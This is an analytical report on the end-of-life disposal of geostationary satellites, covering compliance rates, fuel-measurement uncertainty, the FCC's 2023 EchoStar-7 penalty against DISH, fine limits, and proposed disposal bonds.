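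The two regions also differ in that geostationary satellites need engines for station-keeping, while many small satellites in low orbit have none. That can't fully explain the gap, because large satellites in low orbit also do badly. ESA expects only 57 per cent of those over a tonne that have ended their missions since 2020 to leave within 25 years. Guidelines seem to work much better where the operator wants the space back.

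### What the record shows about the FCC's rule

National regulation is the explanation most relevant to licence conditions, and it has some expert support. Fernand Alby, a debris specialist at the French space agency, told SpaceNews in early 2008 that regulation in the United States and Britain, and soon in France, gave operators clear incentives to remove their old satellites.

The FCC's minimum height is hard to credit for the jump in success rates in 2005–2008, because almost every satellite reaching retirement then was old enough to be exempt. American operators were not ahead of others at that point either. According to the 2007 count, by the end of 2006 they had met the recommendation with 11 of the 34 satellites they had retired since 1997, or 32 per cent.

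American results improved after that. In 2008, three of five American satellites reached a proper graveyard orbit. In 2011, all six retired American civil satellites did so, according to NASA. SpaceNews reported that the five civil and commercial satellites retired in 2014 all went more than 200 km above the ring. Liou (2018) told a UN committee in *U.S. Space Debris Environment, Operations, and Research Updates* that American operators raised all three of their retired satellites by at least 264 km in 2017. These results cover only a few separate years and the tests differ slightly, but they are much better than 8 out of 26.

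All six satellites from 2011 had launched by 2000, and so had two of the three from 2017. The minimum height in the general rule did not apply to any of these eight. The FCC may still have influenced their operators through the terms of individual licences, or because the operators would need more licences later. An operator might also have adopted one disposal policy for its whole fleet once it knew its newer satellites would have to comply. Orbital data cannot separate these effects from the influence of the international guidelines, which recommended the same height.

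Nobody appears to have published a success rate for US-licensed satellites launched after 18 March 2002, which are the ones the minimum height applies to. ESA's headline rates cover the whole world. Even by 2018, few satellites launched after that date had retired. Of the 16 that ESA lists for that year, only five had, and they were European, Indian and Chinese. Four of the five reached a proper graveyard orbit, although the FCC's rule did not apply to them as American satellites.

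AMC-9, an American satellite from the relevant period, launched in 2003 and suffered a serious fault in 2017. Its operator regained partial control and raised it to an orbit between 277 and 430 km above the ring, according to Liou. That perigee would satisfy the formula for a typical satellite. The operator did this even though the rule's exception for catastrophic failure might have excused it. But the operator also needed to move a drifting satellite away from its neighbours, so the case is only weak evidence on whether the rule made the difference.

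A researcher could calculate the missing rate, since ESA's inventories name the satellites and the FCC's licensing files are public. The best test would compare American satellites that retired in the same years, some launched just before the cut-off and others just after. Comparing foreign satellites from the same launch years would show how much of any difference came from newer designs. The main obstacle is that only three to six American satellites retired in each of the years described above, so one or two failures could change the result.

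## Why satellite operators miss the disposal orbit

An operator that leaves an old satellite too low may have wanted a few more weeks of income, misjudged the fuel, lost control of the satellite, or never intended to raise it higher than its own business required. A regulator's penalties can discourage some of these, but they can't restore control of a satellite that has failed.

### The price of the last climb

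The fuel needed for disposal follows from the energy of the orbit. Per kilogram of satellite, that energy is −μ/2a, where a is the orbit's average radius and μ is a constant for the Earth's gravity. A small burn along the direction of travel adds energy of v × Δv, and a small increase in radius requires μ × Δa / 2a². Setting the two equal, and using v² = μ/a for a circular orbit, gives:

Δv ≈ v × Δa / 2a

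Raising a satellite above geostationary orbit takes a velocity change of about 0.036 m/s per kilometre, so a 300 km rise takes about 11 m/s. EchoStar-7, which led to the FCC's first space debris penalty, stopped about 122 km above geostationary orbit, a rise that takes about 4.5 m/s.

Converting these speeds into money requires some assumptions about the satellite. Kim and Ahn (2025), in *System Architecting for GEO Communication Satellite Considering On-Orbit Refueling*, modelled one with a mass of 1,930 kg without propellant, which needs 50 m/s a year for station-keeping and earns $70 million a year when new. Its hydrazine engine has a specific impulse of 230 seconds, a measure of how much push it gets from each kilogram of propellant. The income is an input they chose for their model, not a figure from a company's accounts. On these assumptions, disposal costs the following:

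| Rise above the ring | Delta-v | Propellant | Station-keeping given up | Income given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 km | 2.73 m/s | 2.3 kg | 20 days | $3.8 million |
| 122 km | 4.45 m/s | 3.8 kg | 32 days | $6.2 million |
| 300 km | 10.94 m/s | 9.4 kg | 80 days | $15.3 million |

Going from 122 km to 300 km would therefore take 5.6 kg of propellant, or 47 days of service worth about $9 million. ESA (2008) estimated that the full 300 km takes as much propellant as three months of station-keeping, close to the 80 days calculated here. The FCC staff estimated two to three months for the climb from 150 to 300 km, which looks high because the formula gives about 40 days. The staff may have included a safety margin.

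An old satellite probably earns less than $70 million a year. In Kim and Ahn's model, ageing technology alone cuts income to 57 per cent of its starting level by year fifteen, although market growth makes up some of the loss. If ageing were the only factor, the 47 days would be worth about $5 million.

But the same fuel can last much longer than 47 days if the operator has stopped making north–south burns, because the satellite then needs only a fraction of the usual 50 m/s a year. If it needed 5 m/s a year, the fuel for the last 178 km would keep it in place for almost sixteen months. The satellite would earn less, since simple fixed dishes can lose its signal, but the operator could still be much more tempted to keep it going than the three-month figure suggests.

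Extra fuel costs a small fraction before launch of what it is worth at the end of a satellite's life. For Kim and Ahn's satellite to have an extra 5.6 kg left after fifteen years, it would have to lift off about 15 kg heavier, because it burns propellant to carry propellant. At their assumed launch price of $10,000 a kilogram, that adds about $150,000. But loading more fuel doesn't remove the temptation to spend it on service instead of disposal.

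### Measuring fuel in a nearly empty tank

Even an operator that intends to keep enough fuel has trouble knowing how much is left. A float like the one in a car's tank does not work without gravity, as TV Technology's *Purdue University and Lockheed Develop Technique to Save Aging Satellites* explains. Operators have to estimate the fuel indirectly, and the usual methods are least accurate near the end of a satellite's life, when the operator needs to know whether it can still reach the disposal orbit.

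The most common way to estimate how much propellant remains is bookkeeping. Engineers start with the amount loaded before launch and subtract what they calculate each burn has used. Every calculation is slightly off, because thrusters vary in efficiency, and the errors add up. *Thermal Propellant Gauging* (Lautenschütz, Scharringhausen and Schwarz, 2025) gives figures for EDRS-C, a European satellite that relays data from other spacecraft. Between October 2019 and June 2023, the estimated contents of one tank fell from 415 kg to 328 kg, while the uncertainty rose from 7.6 kg to 8.5 kg. An uncertainty of 8.5 kg is under 3 per cent of 328 kg, but it would be more than 40 per cent if only 20 kg remained.

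Engineers can also estimate the remaining propellant from the pressure of the gas that pushes it out of the tank. As propellant leaves, the gas expands and its pressure drops, provided no gas is added. When the tank is nearly full, the gas takes up little space, so losing a little propellant lowers the pressure noticeably. If there are 10 litres of gas and one litre of propellant leaves, the pressure falls by 9 per cent at constant temperature. When the tank is nearly empty and holds 500 litres of gas, the same loss lowers the pressure by only 0.2 per cent, which a sensor can easily miss.

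Torgovitsky's *Propellant-Remaining Modeling* analyses the errors for GOES-I, an American weather satellite that carried more than 420 kg of fuel and 670 kg of oxidizer. Twenty kilograms of propellant could add a year to its life, and leaving the ring might take an extra 3 to 4 kg of fuel. With about 413 kg of fuel used, the gas method had an uncertainty of 12.8 kg at three standard deviations, the usual engineering allowance for a bad case. That is more than three times the amount needed for disposal. GOES-I, renamed GOES-8 after launch, still reached a proper graveyard orbit in 2004, so an operator can make up for poor measurement by keeping enough fuel in reserve.

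In a third method, engineers switch on the tank's heaters and compare the temperature curve with a computer model, because a nearly empty tank warms faster than a full one. The method gets more accurate as the tank empties. On EDRS-C, its uncertainty for the same tank fell from about 48 kg in 2019 to about 37 kg in 2023, which was still much worse than bookkeeping. The operators plan to rely mainly on heat measurements near the end of the satellite's life, which they expect in about 2038.

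Heating is slow, though. In 2023, warming one EDRS-C tank by 8 degrees took about four and a half days, and the controllers could not fire thrusters during that time. Measuring both tanks took about four weeks. The work should go faster when the tanks are emptier, and the team plans to take a measurement every week by then.

Operators can also use better fuel measurements to keep satellites in service longer. Researchers at Purdue University and Lockheed Martin used heat to measure the fuel in each tank of two ageing satellites, then evened out the tanks by moving fuel between them over a year and a half. TV Technology reported that this added six months of useful life.

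### What it costs to be 99 per cent sure

The fuel estimate may be wrong, so a careful operator has to retire the satellite while it appears to have more fuel than the manoeuvre needs. If the errors follow a bell curve, being 99 per cent sure of having enough fuel means holding back an extra 2.33 standard deviations. Kim and Ahn's satellite uses about 43 kg a year for station-keeping, so each kilogram of standard deviation means retiring it about 20 days earlier and losing $3.8 million in income. With a standard deviation of 4 kg, the safety margin would cost about as much as the climb to 300 km.

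*Eurostar 2000 Disposal on a Graveyard Orbit*, by Mignon, Raballand and colleagues, describes a satellite that retired in 2003 after more than ten years of service. The pre-launch plan reserved propellant for a velocity change of 6 m/s, with a probability above 99 per cent that it would be available. That was enough to raise the orbit by only 165 km, well short of the international recommendation, although the satellite was otherwise fully operational.

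Its controllers tried to raise it as high as the remaining fuel allowed. They made thirteen burns while at least 99 per cent sure that propellant remained, then six more with greater caution. As a tank runs dry, bubbles enter the fuel lines and the thrust becomes erratic, which can tip the satellite over and break its radio link before the controllers have switched it off. Bubbles disturbed the eighteenth burn. The team stopped after the nineteenth, with two tanks empty and the satellite still pointing at the Earth.

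The satellite turned out to have 9.79 m/s available, 3.79 m/s more than its guaranteed reserve. At 50 m/s a year, the difference is about four weeks of service, which fairly illustrates how much service an operator gives up to be certain of the reserve, though another satellite might have had less to spare.

The controllers also saved fuel through the shape of the final orbit. They chose a slightly elliptical orbit with its lowest point towards the Sun, because pressure from sunlight turns such an orbit without stretching it much. This replaced the extra height that the standard formula adds to allow for sunlight, and reduced the delta-v they needed from 10.4 to 9.5 m/s. They still used nearly all the fuel they had. The final perigee was 243.5 km above the ring, and six months later it was 257 km. Under the 250 km threshold used in the count for 1997–2004, the satellite might have passed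 or failed depending on the month.

The international standard *Space systems — Disposal of satellites operating at geosynchronous altitude* (ISO, 2019) now calls for a larger reserve, with enough fuel to reach the disposal orbit at three standard deviations, or about 99.9 per cent of the time if the errors follow a bell curve. It also requires a design with at least a 90 per cent chance of both having enough fuel for disposal and removing the stored energy afterwards. A fleet that only just met the second requirement could fail one time in ten and still comply. Recent success rates of 70 to 90 per cent are therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than they first appear.

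### Satellites that fail without warning

An operator can't use a satellite's fuel reserve if the satellite stops responding. Intelsat 4, which served customers from 72° East, "unexpectedly failed in early 2010", according to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2012). Intelsat had no reason to want this, since it lost a working satellite and needed seven months to restore service from that position.

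Galaxy 15 caused more trouble for other operators. Its controllers lost command of it in 2010, and by June it was drifting east through the ring without responding, as TV Technology's *Satellite Update June 18 2010* (2010) reported. The FCC temporarily allowed the licensee to keep sending control signals outside the satellite's assigned position, and Galaxy 12 took its place. A tracking analyst who made a final record in June would have listed Galaxy 15 as dead, but Intelsat regained control of it at the end of the year.

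Failures like these are too rare to explain the old record. Kim and Ahn use a reliability curve from earlier research on satellite failures. Its parameters imply that about 8 per cent of satellites with a fifteen-year design life fail before reaching that age. Some of those would still be able to make a disposal burn, as AMC-9 did in 2017. But many satellites stay in service beyond their design life, and the curve does not cover those later years.

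From 1997 to 2004, owners other than Russia abandoned 11 of 85 retired satellites, or 13 per cent. Sudden failures and unexpected fuel shortages could account for most of these. Russia abandoned 26 of 32, which is ten times the rate the curve implies. Even if Russian satellites were less reliable, failures cannot plausibly explain most of these cases. Russian operators must often have launched satellites without enough fuel for disposal, used the fuel for something else, or chosen not to carry out the disposal.

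### Who gains from each kilometre

Between 1997 and 2004, owners outside Russia raised 36 satellites high enough for disposal and another 38 only part of the way. An operator gets most of its own benefit from the first part of the climb, which helps explain why some stopped too low.

According to ISO, a working satellite stays within about 37.5 km of its intended height, and routine operations take place within about 75 km. An operator that wants to free the position for a replacement therefore needs to raise the old satellite by perhaps 75 km, which costs about $3.8 million on the assumptions above. Raising it another 225 km costs a further $11.5 million and mostly protects other companies.

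An operator that raises a satellite 75 km above the geostationary ring gets its assigned position back within hours. For small changes in height, the satellite drifts west by about 360 × 1.5 × Δa / a degrees a day, where a is the ring's radius and Δa is the height gained. At 75 km this is almost one degree a day. The satellite therefore takes about a year to pass over every other operator's position, and does so again the next year, with no fuel to avoid other satellites.

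Jehn and colleagues noted that some operators kept only enough fuel for this first part of the climb. At least some partial disposals were therefore deliberate. An operator with many satellites has more reason to complete the climb, because its dead satellites would otherwise drift around the ring and repeatedly pass its working ones. Intelsat's good record before the FCC's rule fits this explanation, although its long experience with graveyard orbits may have mattered just as much.

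### Putting the date off

Operators can postpone the choice between income and disposal by hiring another spacecraft to take over station-keeping. Intelsat 901 was the first satellite to receive this service, under a contract with the American aerospace company Northrop Grumman. The contract covered five more years of service and then a move to the satellite's final orbit. Intelsat announced in April 2025 that the mission was complete. The servicing vehicle was then free to serve another customer, as SatNews' *Northrop Grumman Expands Satellite Life Extension Services* (2024) had said it would be.

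A second vehicle docked with Intelsat 10-02 in 2021, initially for five years. The companies later added four years, so Intelsat expected nine extra years. Intelsat also planned to extend the lives of four satellites by 2027, one of them by at least six years.

This arrangement has advantages for disposal. The servicing vehicle carries the fuel for the final climb, so an error in measuring the old satellite's tanks no longer matters much. It can probably also move a satellite whose engine has failed. The owner keeps earning, and the contract already names a company to do the disposal.

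An operator that expects to hire a servicing vehicle might use its disposal fuel to stay in service, then find that the vehicle is late, too expensive or unable to dock. Kim and Ahn assume that 1 per cent of refuelling visits will end with the loss of the customer's satellite. That is a modest risk for a commercial service, but such a loss could leave a dead satellite in the geostationary ring.

Refuelling could change the calculation in a similar way. Orbit Fab, a company developing the service, has advertised up to 100 kg of hydrazine for $20 million. Kim and Ahn derived a fixed price of $4 million plus $160,000 a kilogram from this offer. The 5.6 kg needed to raise their satellite from 122 km to 300 km would cost about $4.9 million, roughly half the income the same fuel could earn. But a full delivery would allow more than two years of station-keeping, so an operator that orders fuel will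 probably do so to keep the satellite in service, and face the disposal decision again later. Satellites also need a suitable fuel port, which many older ones lack.

### Could not, or would not

A satellite with an empty tank cannot climb to the disposal orbit, even if its operator wants it to. But the tank may be empty because the operator chose a small fuel reserve years earlier, or continued service after the fuel estimates became unreliable. Many cases that look like inability at the end therefore involve some unwillingness earlier. The Eurostar controllers, by contrast, wanted to meet the recommendation but had only the reserve that someone had fixed before launch.

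ACTS, an experimental NASA satellite, is hard to classify. In 2000 its operators discovered that it had much less propellant than they expected. They moved it to the stable point at 105° West, which limited how far it would drift, and used it there until they retired it in April 2004. But this left it in the geostationary ring, and the orbital data alone can't show whether it could have made a partial climb in 2000.

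Rascom, a pan-African satellite organisation, was willing to plan for disposal even when service time was scarce. Its first satellite, launched in December 2007, developed a leak in the system that pressurises its fuel. The leak cut the satellite's expected life to about two and a half years, which made every extra month of service unusually valuable to the owner. Even so, SpaceNews reported that Rascom brought the satellite into service, using smaller thrusters, only after concluding that enough pressure would remain for disposal.

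The shape of a satellite's final orbit gives outsiders some clues about why it ended up too low. Raising a circular orbit takes burns on both sides of the Earth, because a burn on one side lifts the opposite side. Of the five satellites that Jehn and colleagues listed as too low in 2004, India's Insat IIB ended up between 9 and 160 km above the ring, which looks like a manoeuvre that stopped halfway through lack of fuel or a fault. The other four had nearly circular orbits, such as Brazilsat 2's at 170 to 190 km, which fits a deliberate target. A nearly circular orbit doesn't prove that the operator chose that height, however, because careful controllers can balance their burns until the fuel runs out.

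Radio signals could help explain why some satellites were never moved towards the disposal orbit. If a satellite carried customers' traffic until its last day of service and still responded to commands afterwards, sudden failure would be an unconvincing explanation for leaving it in place. A long radio silence before it began to drift would make failure more plausible. Observers would need records of both transmissions and orbits, and even these would not show how much fuel remained.

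A pattern across many satellites would be better evidence of how an operator plans its fuel than any single case. Operators that reserve enough fuel to be 99 per cent confident of reaching the disposal orbit should usually have some left over, so if they use it all, most of their satellites should finish well above the minimum altitude. An operator that reserves only the amount it expects to need would see about half of its satellites fall short, even though each shortfall looked like bad luck. All fourteen successful disposals in 2018 had perigees at least 275 km above the geostationary ring, which suggests that those operators planned with some margin. Anyone judging the operators of the satellites that failed would need to examine those satellites in the same way.

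The best evidence of why an operator missed the disposal orbit is in its own files, because tracking data don't include its disposal conditions or fuel estimates. Under ISO's standard, operators are to write down in advance the conditions that will trigger disposal, such as the fuel remaining or the loss of a backup system, and check them throughout the mission. An investigator could compare those conditions with the dated fuel estimates to see whether the operator carried on after it should have stopped.

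## The EchoStar-7 settlement and whether the penalty deters

The FCC has penalised one operator, the American satellite television company DISH, for leaving a satellite, EchoStar-7, too low. DISH settled the case in October 2023 through a consent decree, in which a company accepts terms in exchange for the end of an investigation. It admitted liability, agreed to a compliance plan and paid $150,000, which is probably far less than it earned by keeping the satellite in service too long.

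### How an exempt satellite acquired a disposal duty

EchoStar-7 launched on 21 February 2002, 25 days too early for the minimum height in the FCC's general rule to apply. DISH took on a disposal duty eight years later, when it asked to move the satellite by a tenth of a degree.

In 2010 DISH wanted to move EchoStar-7 about 74 km along the geostationary ring to make room for a newer satellite, EchoStar-14. It argued that such a small move did not require a debris plan. Spectrum Five, a company that hoped to put its own satellite nearby, objected, partly because there was no plan, and an FCC official asked DISH for one by email. DISH complied. In its *Amendment to Application for Minor Modification of Authority* (2010), it promised to raise the satellite at least 300 km at the end of its life, although it noted in a footnote that the satellite's launch date exempted it from the FCC's formula.

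DISH estimated that the climb would take less than 11 kg of fuel and committed to reserving 11 kg. It said it had allowed an adequate margin for measurement error. It planned to track the fuel by bookkeeping and tank pressure, but either method's error can be as large as the whole reserve.

The FCC approved the move in October 2012 and made the terms of DISH's application binding. DISH had 30 days to decline the licence on those terms, and not responding counted as acceptance. The agency also extended the licence by ten years, to 22 April 2022, according to TV Technology's *Satellite Update* (2012). Attaching disposal plans to modified licences was an established way to apply them to older satellites. The FCC had done so before it adopted its general rules in 2004, according to The Space Review.

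In its 2012 order, the FCC waived the venting rule for two of the satellite's oxidizer tanks, which DISH could not vent. By design, the tanks were sealed shortly after launch with about 20 kg of nitrogen tetroxide in each, and only a visiting spacecraft could have emptied them. The FCC added that it was not finding the arrangement safe.

### The fuel runs short

DISH later told the FCC that it expected to start the disposal manoeuvre in May 2022, when EchoStar-7 would be twenty years old. Forrester's *FCC fines Dish's EchoStar over satellite debris* (2023) gave the satellite's planned lifetime as 12 years, while Seradata's *FCC issues first space debris fine to DISH Network for Echostar 7* (2023) put it at 15.

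In February 2022, DISH noticed that its burns were not moving the satellite as expected. It investigated, found that little propellant was left and alerted the FCC immediately. In May it reported that it had retired the satellite about 122 km above the ring.

Seradata lists the final orbit as 35,889 by 35,933 km, which puts the perigee lower still, at only 103 km above the ring. It warned that gravity could eventually bring the satellite back across the ring. The allowances in the FCC's formula suggest a somewhat milder outcome. Subtracting 35 km for gravity and about 30 km for sunlight leaves the perigee roughly 40 km above the ring, just above satellites holding their positions but well inside the 75 km zone where operators carry out routine manoeuvres.

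### What the FCC found, and DISH's defence

The FCC (2023) announced the settlement, numbered DA 23-888, on 2 October 2023. The agency relied on section 301 of the Communications Act, which forbids anyone to operate a radio station except as their licence allows, and on the matching rule for satellites. DISH's plan was part of its licence, so failing to carry it out broke the licence. The agency did not rely on its minimum height rule.

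In a statement that Forrester quoted, DISH pointed out that the FCC had explicitly exempted EchoStar-7 from the minimum height and had made no specific finding that the satellite posed a debris danger. The company also cited its long record of flying a large fleet safely.

DISH was right about the exemption, and the FCC's *Satellite Licensing and Enforcement Involving Non-Governmental Entities*, a 2024 presentation, gives the same cut-off date. But the exemption did not cover a promise in DISH's own licence. The FCC found that DISH had neither reserved enough fuel nor accounted for uncertainty in measuring it, though it had promised both in its plan. The agency's argument about the danger was its long-standing one, that small risks accumulate. The risk from EchoStar-7 cannot easily be corrected, since DISH no longer controls the satellite and refuelling it is not practicable.

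DISH chose the 300 km figure itself, and a vaguer promise, such as raising the satellite as far as its fuel allowed, would have been much harder to break. The general rule limits how far applicants can exploit this for satellites launched after the cut-off, but an operator's lawyers might now advise it to promise only the minimum.

### What the compliance plan requires

The FCC gave DISH 30 days to appoint a senior manager as compliance officer, SpaceNews reported. DISH also had to improve how it tracks propellant, give more detail about how and when it will dispose of each working satellite, and train its employees in the rules. It must review each satellite's disposal plan every year, so that it learns of a propellant shortage in time to act.

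These duties covered a fleet of seven working satellites and could cost DISH much more than the fine. If DISH reserved one more kilogram of propellant on each of seven satellites like the one Kim and Ahn modelled, it would lose about 60 days of service in total, worth $11 million, or $6.5 million after allowing for ageing. Better measurements might let DISH keep some satellites in service longer, offsetting part of that loss.

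### The operator's choice as an inequality

An operator that cares only about money will keep its disposal promise when

C < p × F + B + L + G

C is the cost of keeping the promise. On the other side, p is the chance that the regulator imposes a penalty and F is the size of the penalty. B is any bond the operator would forfeit, L is the harm to its future licences and reputation, and G is what the operator itself gains from a proper disposal. Like pF, B and L are expected values, since the operator may escape both if the regulator does nothing.

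Nobody has published EchoStar-7's income, but Kim and Ahn's satellite is a reasonable stand-in for its fuel use. The two have almost the same mass without propellant, and the model's fuel for a 300 km climb is close to DISH's own estimate. On that basis, the last 178 km would have cost 47 days of service. The inequality then looks like this:

| Term | Meaning for EchoStar-7 | Value |
|---|---|---|
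| C | Income given up to reach 300 km instead of 122 km | $5–9 million |
| p × F | Expected penalty | At most $150,000 |
| B | Forfeited bond | None |
| L | Harm to future licences and reputation | Unknown |
| G | DISH's own gain from the last 178 km | Probably small |

G is small because the last part of the climb mostly benefits other companies. Even if a penalty had been certain, the fine would have equalled only 2 to 3 per cent of the cost. L and G together would have had to be worth roughly another $5 million to $9 million to make keeping the promise profitable.

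The estimate of C could be too high. EchoStar-14 joined EchoStar-7 in the same cluster in 2010, so the older satellite may have added little income by the end. But the fine alone would have exceeded the value of 47 days of service only if that service was worth less than about $1.2 million a year, which would be very little for a working television satellite.

DISH seems to have believed it had more fuel than it did, and the FCC's findings do not show that it knowingly traded the last climb for seven more weeks of income. The trade-off between fuel and income still matters, because an operator decides years in advance how much spare fuel to keep. By the model's figures, each extra kilogram costs between $0.9 million and $1.6 million in lost service, so a fine of $150,000 would justify holding back at most about 160 grams, when the measurement error can be several kilograms.

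### Was the fine trivial?

The $150,000 penalty was small by DISH Network's standards. The company made a profit of around $200 million in the second quarter of 2023, according to Forrester. The fine was less than 0.1 per cent of that profit and an even smaller share of the quarter's revenue. Seradata also called the penalty relatively small.

The FCC has charged more for another satellite violation. In 2018 Swarm Technologies paid $900,000 after launching and operating four miniature satellites without a licence. The following year L3Harris, a defence contractor, paid $100,000 for 324 transmissions on a frequency it had no permission to use, even though they caused no harmful interference. The DISH penalty was much closer to L3Harris's than to Swarm's. Judging from these three settlements, the FCC treats operating without a licence as considerably worse than breaking the terms of one.

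The chance of a penalty, p, had also been low. The FCC adopted its debris rules in 2004 and took nineteen years to bring its first case under them. An operator choosing its fuel margin in 2015 could reasonably have put p close to zero. The doubt was over whether the FCC would act on a failure, since failures were not hard to detect. Forrester wrote that the US Space Force's trackers first reported the problem with EchoStar-7, whereas the FCC's account is that DISH reported it. Either way, DISH could not have hidden the satellite's final orbit for long.

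Those who take the settlement more seriously point to consequences beyond the fine. Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy think tank, told Payload (*FCC Fines Dish Over Satellite Left In Orbit*) that the admission could expose DISH to claims. He suggested that if EchoStar-7 damages another spacecraft, the US government might be able to pass the cost on to the company. The bill could be very large, but a collision is unlikely enough that DISH can probably leave it out of its budget.

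The cost of the publicity to DISH is harder to estimate. *Echostar-7* (Masson-Zwaan and Johnson, 2024) described the penalty as the first fine for breaking debris mitigation procedures, and newspapers well outside the space trade covered it. DISH's share price fell by about 4 per cent afterwards, cutting its market value by around $100 million, more than 600 times the fine. But DISH was in the middle of a planned merger with its sister company EchoStar, so investors may have been reacting to something else.

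DISH's dependence on the FCC is the strongest reason to think L is large. The company had seven working satellites and had recently ordered another. If a new satellite would earn $70 million a year, an FCC delay of four to seven weeks would cost DISH as much as it saved by missing the 300 km orbit. Two lawyers writing in The Space Review observed that companies in this position would rather pay a modest penalty than risk being found unfit to hold any licence. DISH also gave up its right to challenge the decree or the FCC's authority over the matter.

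However, there is no sign that the FCC delayed any of DISH's later applications because of EchoStar-7. The threat would also be weaker against a company retiring its last satellite and planning no others.

The worldwide record supports the view that fines were never the main reason to comply. In 2017 and 2018, years before anyone had paid a disposal fine, operators successfully disposed of more than 80 per cent of retired geostationary satellites. They must have done so because of the other terms in the inequality, or because of professional habits that it leaves out.

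### How much the FCC may fine

Federal law caps FCC fines according to the type of company, so the agency could not simply have multiplied DISH's fine by fifty. The FCC's *Amendment of Section 1.80(b) of the Commission's Rules* (2022) gave the limits in force when DISH settled, and the FCC's *Annual Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties to Reflect Inflation* (2025) raised them slightly. The FCC's *Enforcement Bureau Affirms Cancellation of Adjustments of Civil Monetary Penalties for Inflation* (2026) confirmed that the agency made no increase for 2026, so the 2025 limits still apply.

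| Type of company | Limit for one continuing violation, 2023 | Limit since January 2025 | Days of income at $70 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common carrier, such as a telephone company | $2,372,677 | $2,513,215 | 13 |
| Broadcaster or cable operator | $593,170 | $628,305 | 3.3 |
| Companies outside the listed categories | $177,951 | $188,491 | 1 |

A satellite television company does not clearly fit any one row. DISH's $150,000 settlement was 84 per cent of the maximum for a single continuing violation if the company belonged in the last row, and about 6 per cent if it belonged in the first. All of the limits are below the $5 million to $9 million that the last part of the climb would have cost.

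The law also limits both the daily fine and the total for one continuing violation, and the total reaches its limit after seven to ten days. A satellite may stay too low for centuries, and its owner would owe no more than for the first ten days. The FCC can impose much larger fines when it finds many separate violations. In 2024 it fined AT&T $57 million over the company's handling of customers' location data. A failed disposal usually involves one satellite and one broken commitment, so the agency has fewer violations to fine.

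In June 2026 the Supreme Court weakened the FCC's position further when it ruled on AT&T's challenge to that fine. The court upheld the agency's system of fines, but only because the fines are not binding by themselves. As the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains, a company can refuse to pay and wait for the Justice Department to sue. The department has five years to do so and must prove the case from scratch before a jury. The fine accrues no interest in the meantime, and the FCC may not hold it against the company in other proceedings unless a court orders payment.

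This lowers p × F, and it may also lower L, because an operator can now contest a fine with less fear for its next licence. The FCC may still be able to consider the conduct behind the fine, and it can probably also use an admission like DISH's, which is part of a settlement and not an unpaid fine. Future operators therefore have more reason to resist making such an admission, although a trial would be expensive and bring more publicity.

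### Enforcement since 2023

The FCC does not appear to have penalised any other operator for a failed disposal between the DISH settlement and December 2026, but it has enforced other commitments written into licences. In January 2026 it announced a settlement with Marlink, a satellite communications company that had given foreign employees access to US infrastructure and customer information in breach of its national security commitments (FCC, 2026). Like the DISH settlement, this was the first of its kind. Marlink's payment was $175,000, according to the law firm Pillsbury's newsletter, *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2026).

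Three years without a second disposal case is weak evidence about whether the penalty deters. American operators retire only a few geostationary satellites a year, so the FCC may have had few failures to pursue. It may also have settled some privately or taken no action. An operator deciding today how much fuel to reserve for disposal has only one fine from which to judge its own risk of being penalised.

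## Bonds and funds that pay for the end in advance

The FCC had to establish a violation and negotiate a settlement before DISH paid anything for EchoStar-7. A regulator that demands security in advance avoids much of that work. The operator hands over money or a guarantee before launch and gets it back after disposing of the satellite properly, so it has a reason to prove that it did. This security is the term B in the compliance inequality, and it was zero for EchoStar-7.

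### Who holds the money, and when they release it

A performance bond works as a threat because the operator loses the money if it fails, whether or not anyone can use that money to repair the failure. A decommissioning fund pays for the work itself, so the work can go ahead even if the company has no money left.

A performance bond usually gives the regulator only a promise of payment. The operator pays a yearly premium to a surety, typically an insurance company, which promises to pay the regulator if the operator fails to meet its obligations. The surety can then claim the money back from the operator, so it has good reason to check the operator's finances first, and it may demand collateral or refuse to issue the bond. With a fund, an independent trustee holds the money and releases it for approved work.

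Bonds and trust funds differ most from fines when a company goes bankrupt. A fine is then one of many debts the company cannot fully pay. A surety must still pay because it owes the regulator its own money, and creditors generally cannot reach money in a properly drawn trust. A parent company's guarantee is weaker because the parent may fail along with its subsidiary. Large satellite operators can go bankrupt, as Intelsat did in 2020, although it kept its fleet running.

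A sale raises a similar problem, since the buyer may be financially weaker than the seller. The regulator can either refuse to transfer the licence until the buyer has posted its own security or keep the seller liable.

### The FCC's 2020 proposal

In 2020, the FCC asked whether satellite licensees should post a bond that the agency would return after successful disposal. In its main example for geostationary satellites, the forfeited amount would be $5 million for a satellite that operates for less than 15 years and $10 million for one that operates for 15 to 20 years, plus $5 million for each year beyond 20.

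| Years in operation before a failed disposal | Amount forfeited |
|---|---|
| Less than 15 | $5 million |
| 15 to 20 | $10 million |
| 22 | $20 million |
| 25 | $35 million |

The amount would rise with age because older satellites are more likely to malfunction before disposal. The operator would first post $5 million, then add enough at each licence extension to cover the most it could forfeit by the end of the new term. An extension from 15 to 20 years would add $5 million, and one from 20 to 25 years another $25 million. The FCC asked for evidence to justify such steep increases. It also suggested a simpler bond of $10 million regardless of the satellite's age.

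To get the bond back, the operator might have to meet the general height rule within six months of ending operations and file a statement with the details. The FCC left open whether a failure to vent the tanks should also count. It also left open whether the operator should post the bond within 30 days of getting its licence or 90 days before launch.

For satellites in other orbits, the forfeited sum in dollars would be the excess mass left in orbit, in kilograms, times the excess number of dead satellites, times the years each would stay up beyond 25. "Excess" meant more than the operator had predicted in its application. Suppose a company's satellites weigh 250 kg each and would stay up for 125 years. Two unpredicted failures would cost it 500 × 2 × 100, or $100,000, while twenty would cost $10 million. Ten times as many failures would cost a hundred times as much, because each failure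 adds to both the mass and the number of satellites. The first few failures would therefore cost very little, and an operator could reduce its exposure by predicting more of them, although that would make its application harder to approve.

### How much a bond would change

A satellite with EchoStar-7's history, retired shortly after its twentieth year, would have forfeited a little over $10 million under the main formula. That is about 70 times what DISH paid, and more than the $5 million to $9 million of income it would have given up to raise the satellite the last 178 km. EchoStar-7 itself would have forfeited nothing, because the bond would have depended on the general height rule, which exempts it. A bond of this size would probably be enough to make an operator that knows how much fuel it has complete the disposal.

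The effect is weaker if the operator is unsure how much fuel it has. If its estimate has a standard deviation of 4 kg, holding back one kilogram more than it expects to need raises the chance of success from 50 to 60 per cent. With $10 million at stake, that increase is worth $1 million, slightly more than the $0.9 million in lost service that a kilogram costs on the lower of the earlier estimates. The third extra kilogram adds only about 8 percentage points, which is worth less than the service lost. An operator that cared only about the bond would therefore hold back about 2 kg extra and succeed just under 70 per cent of the time.

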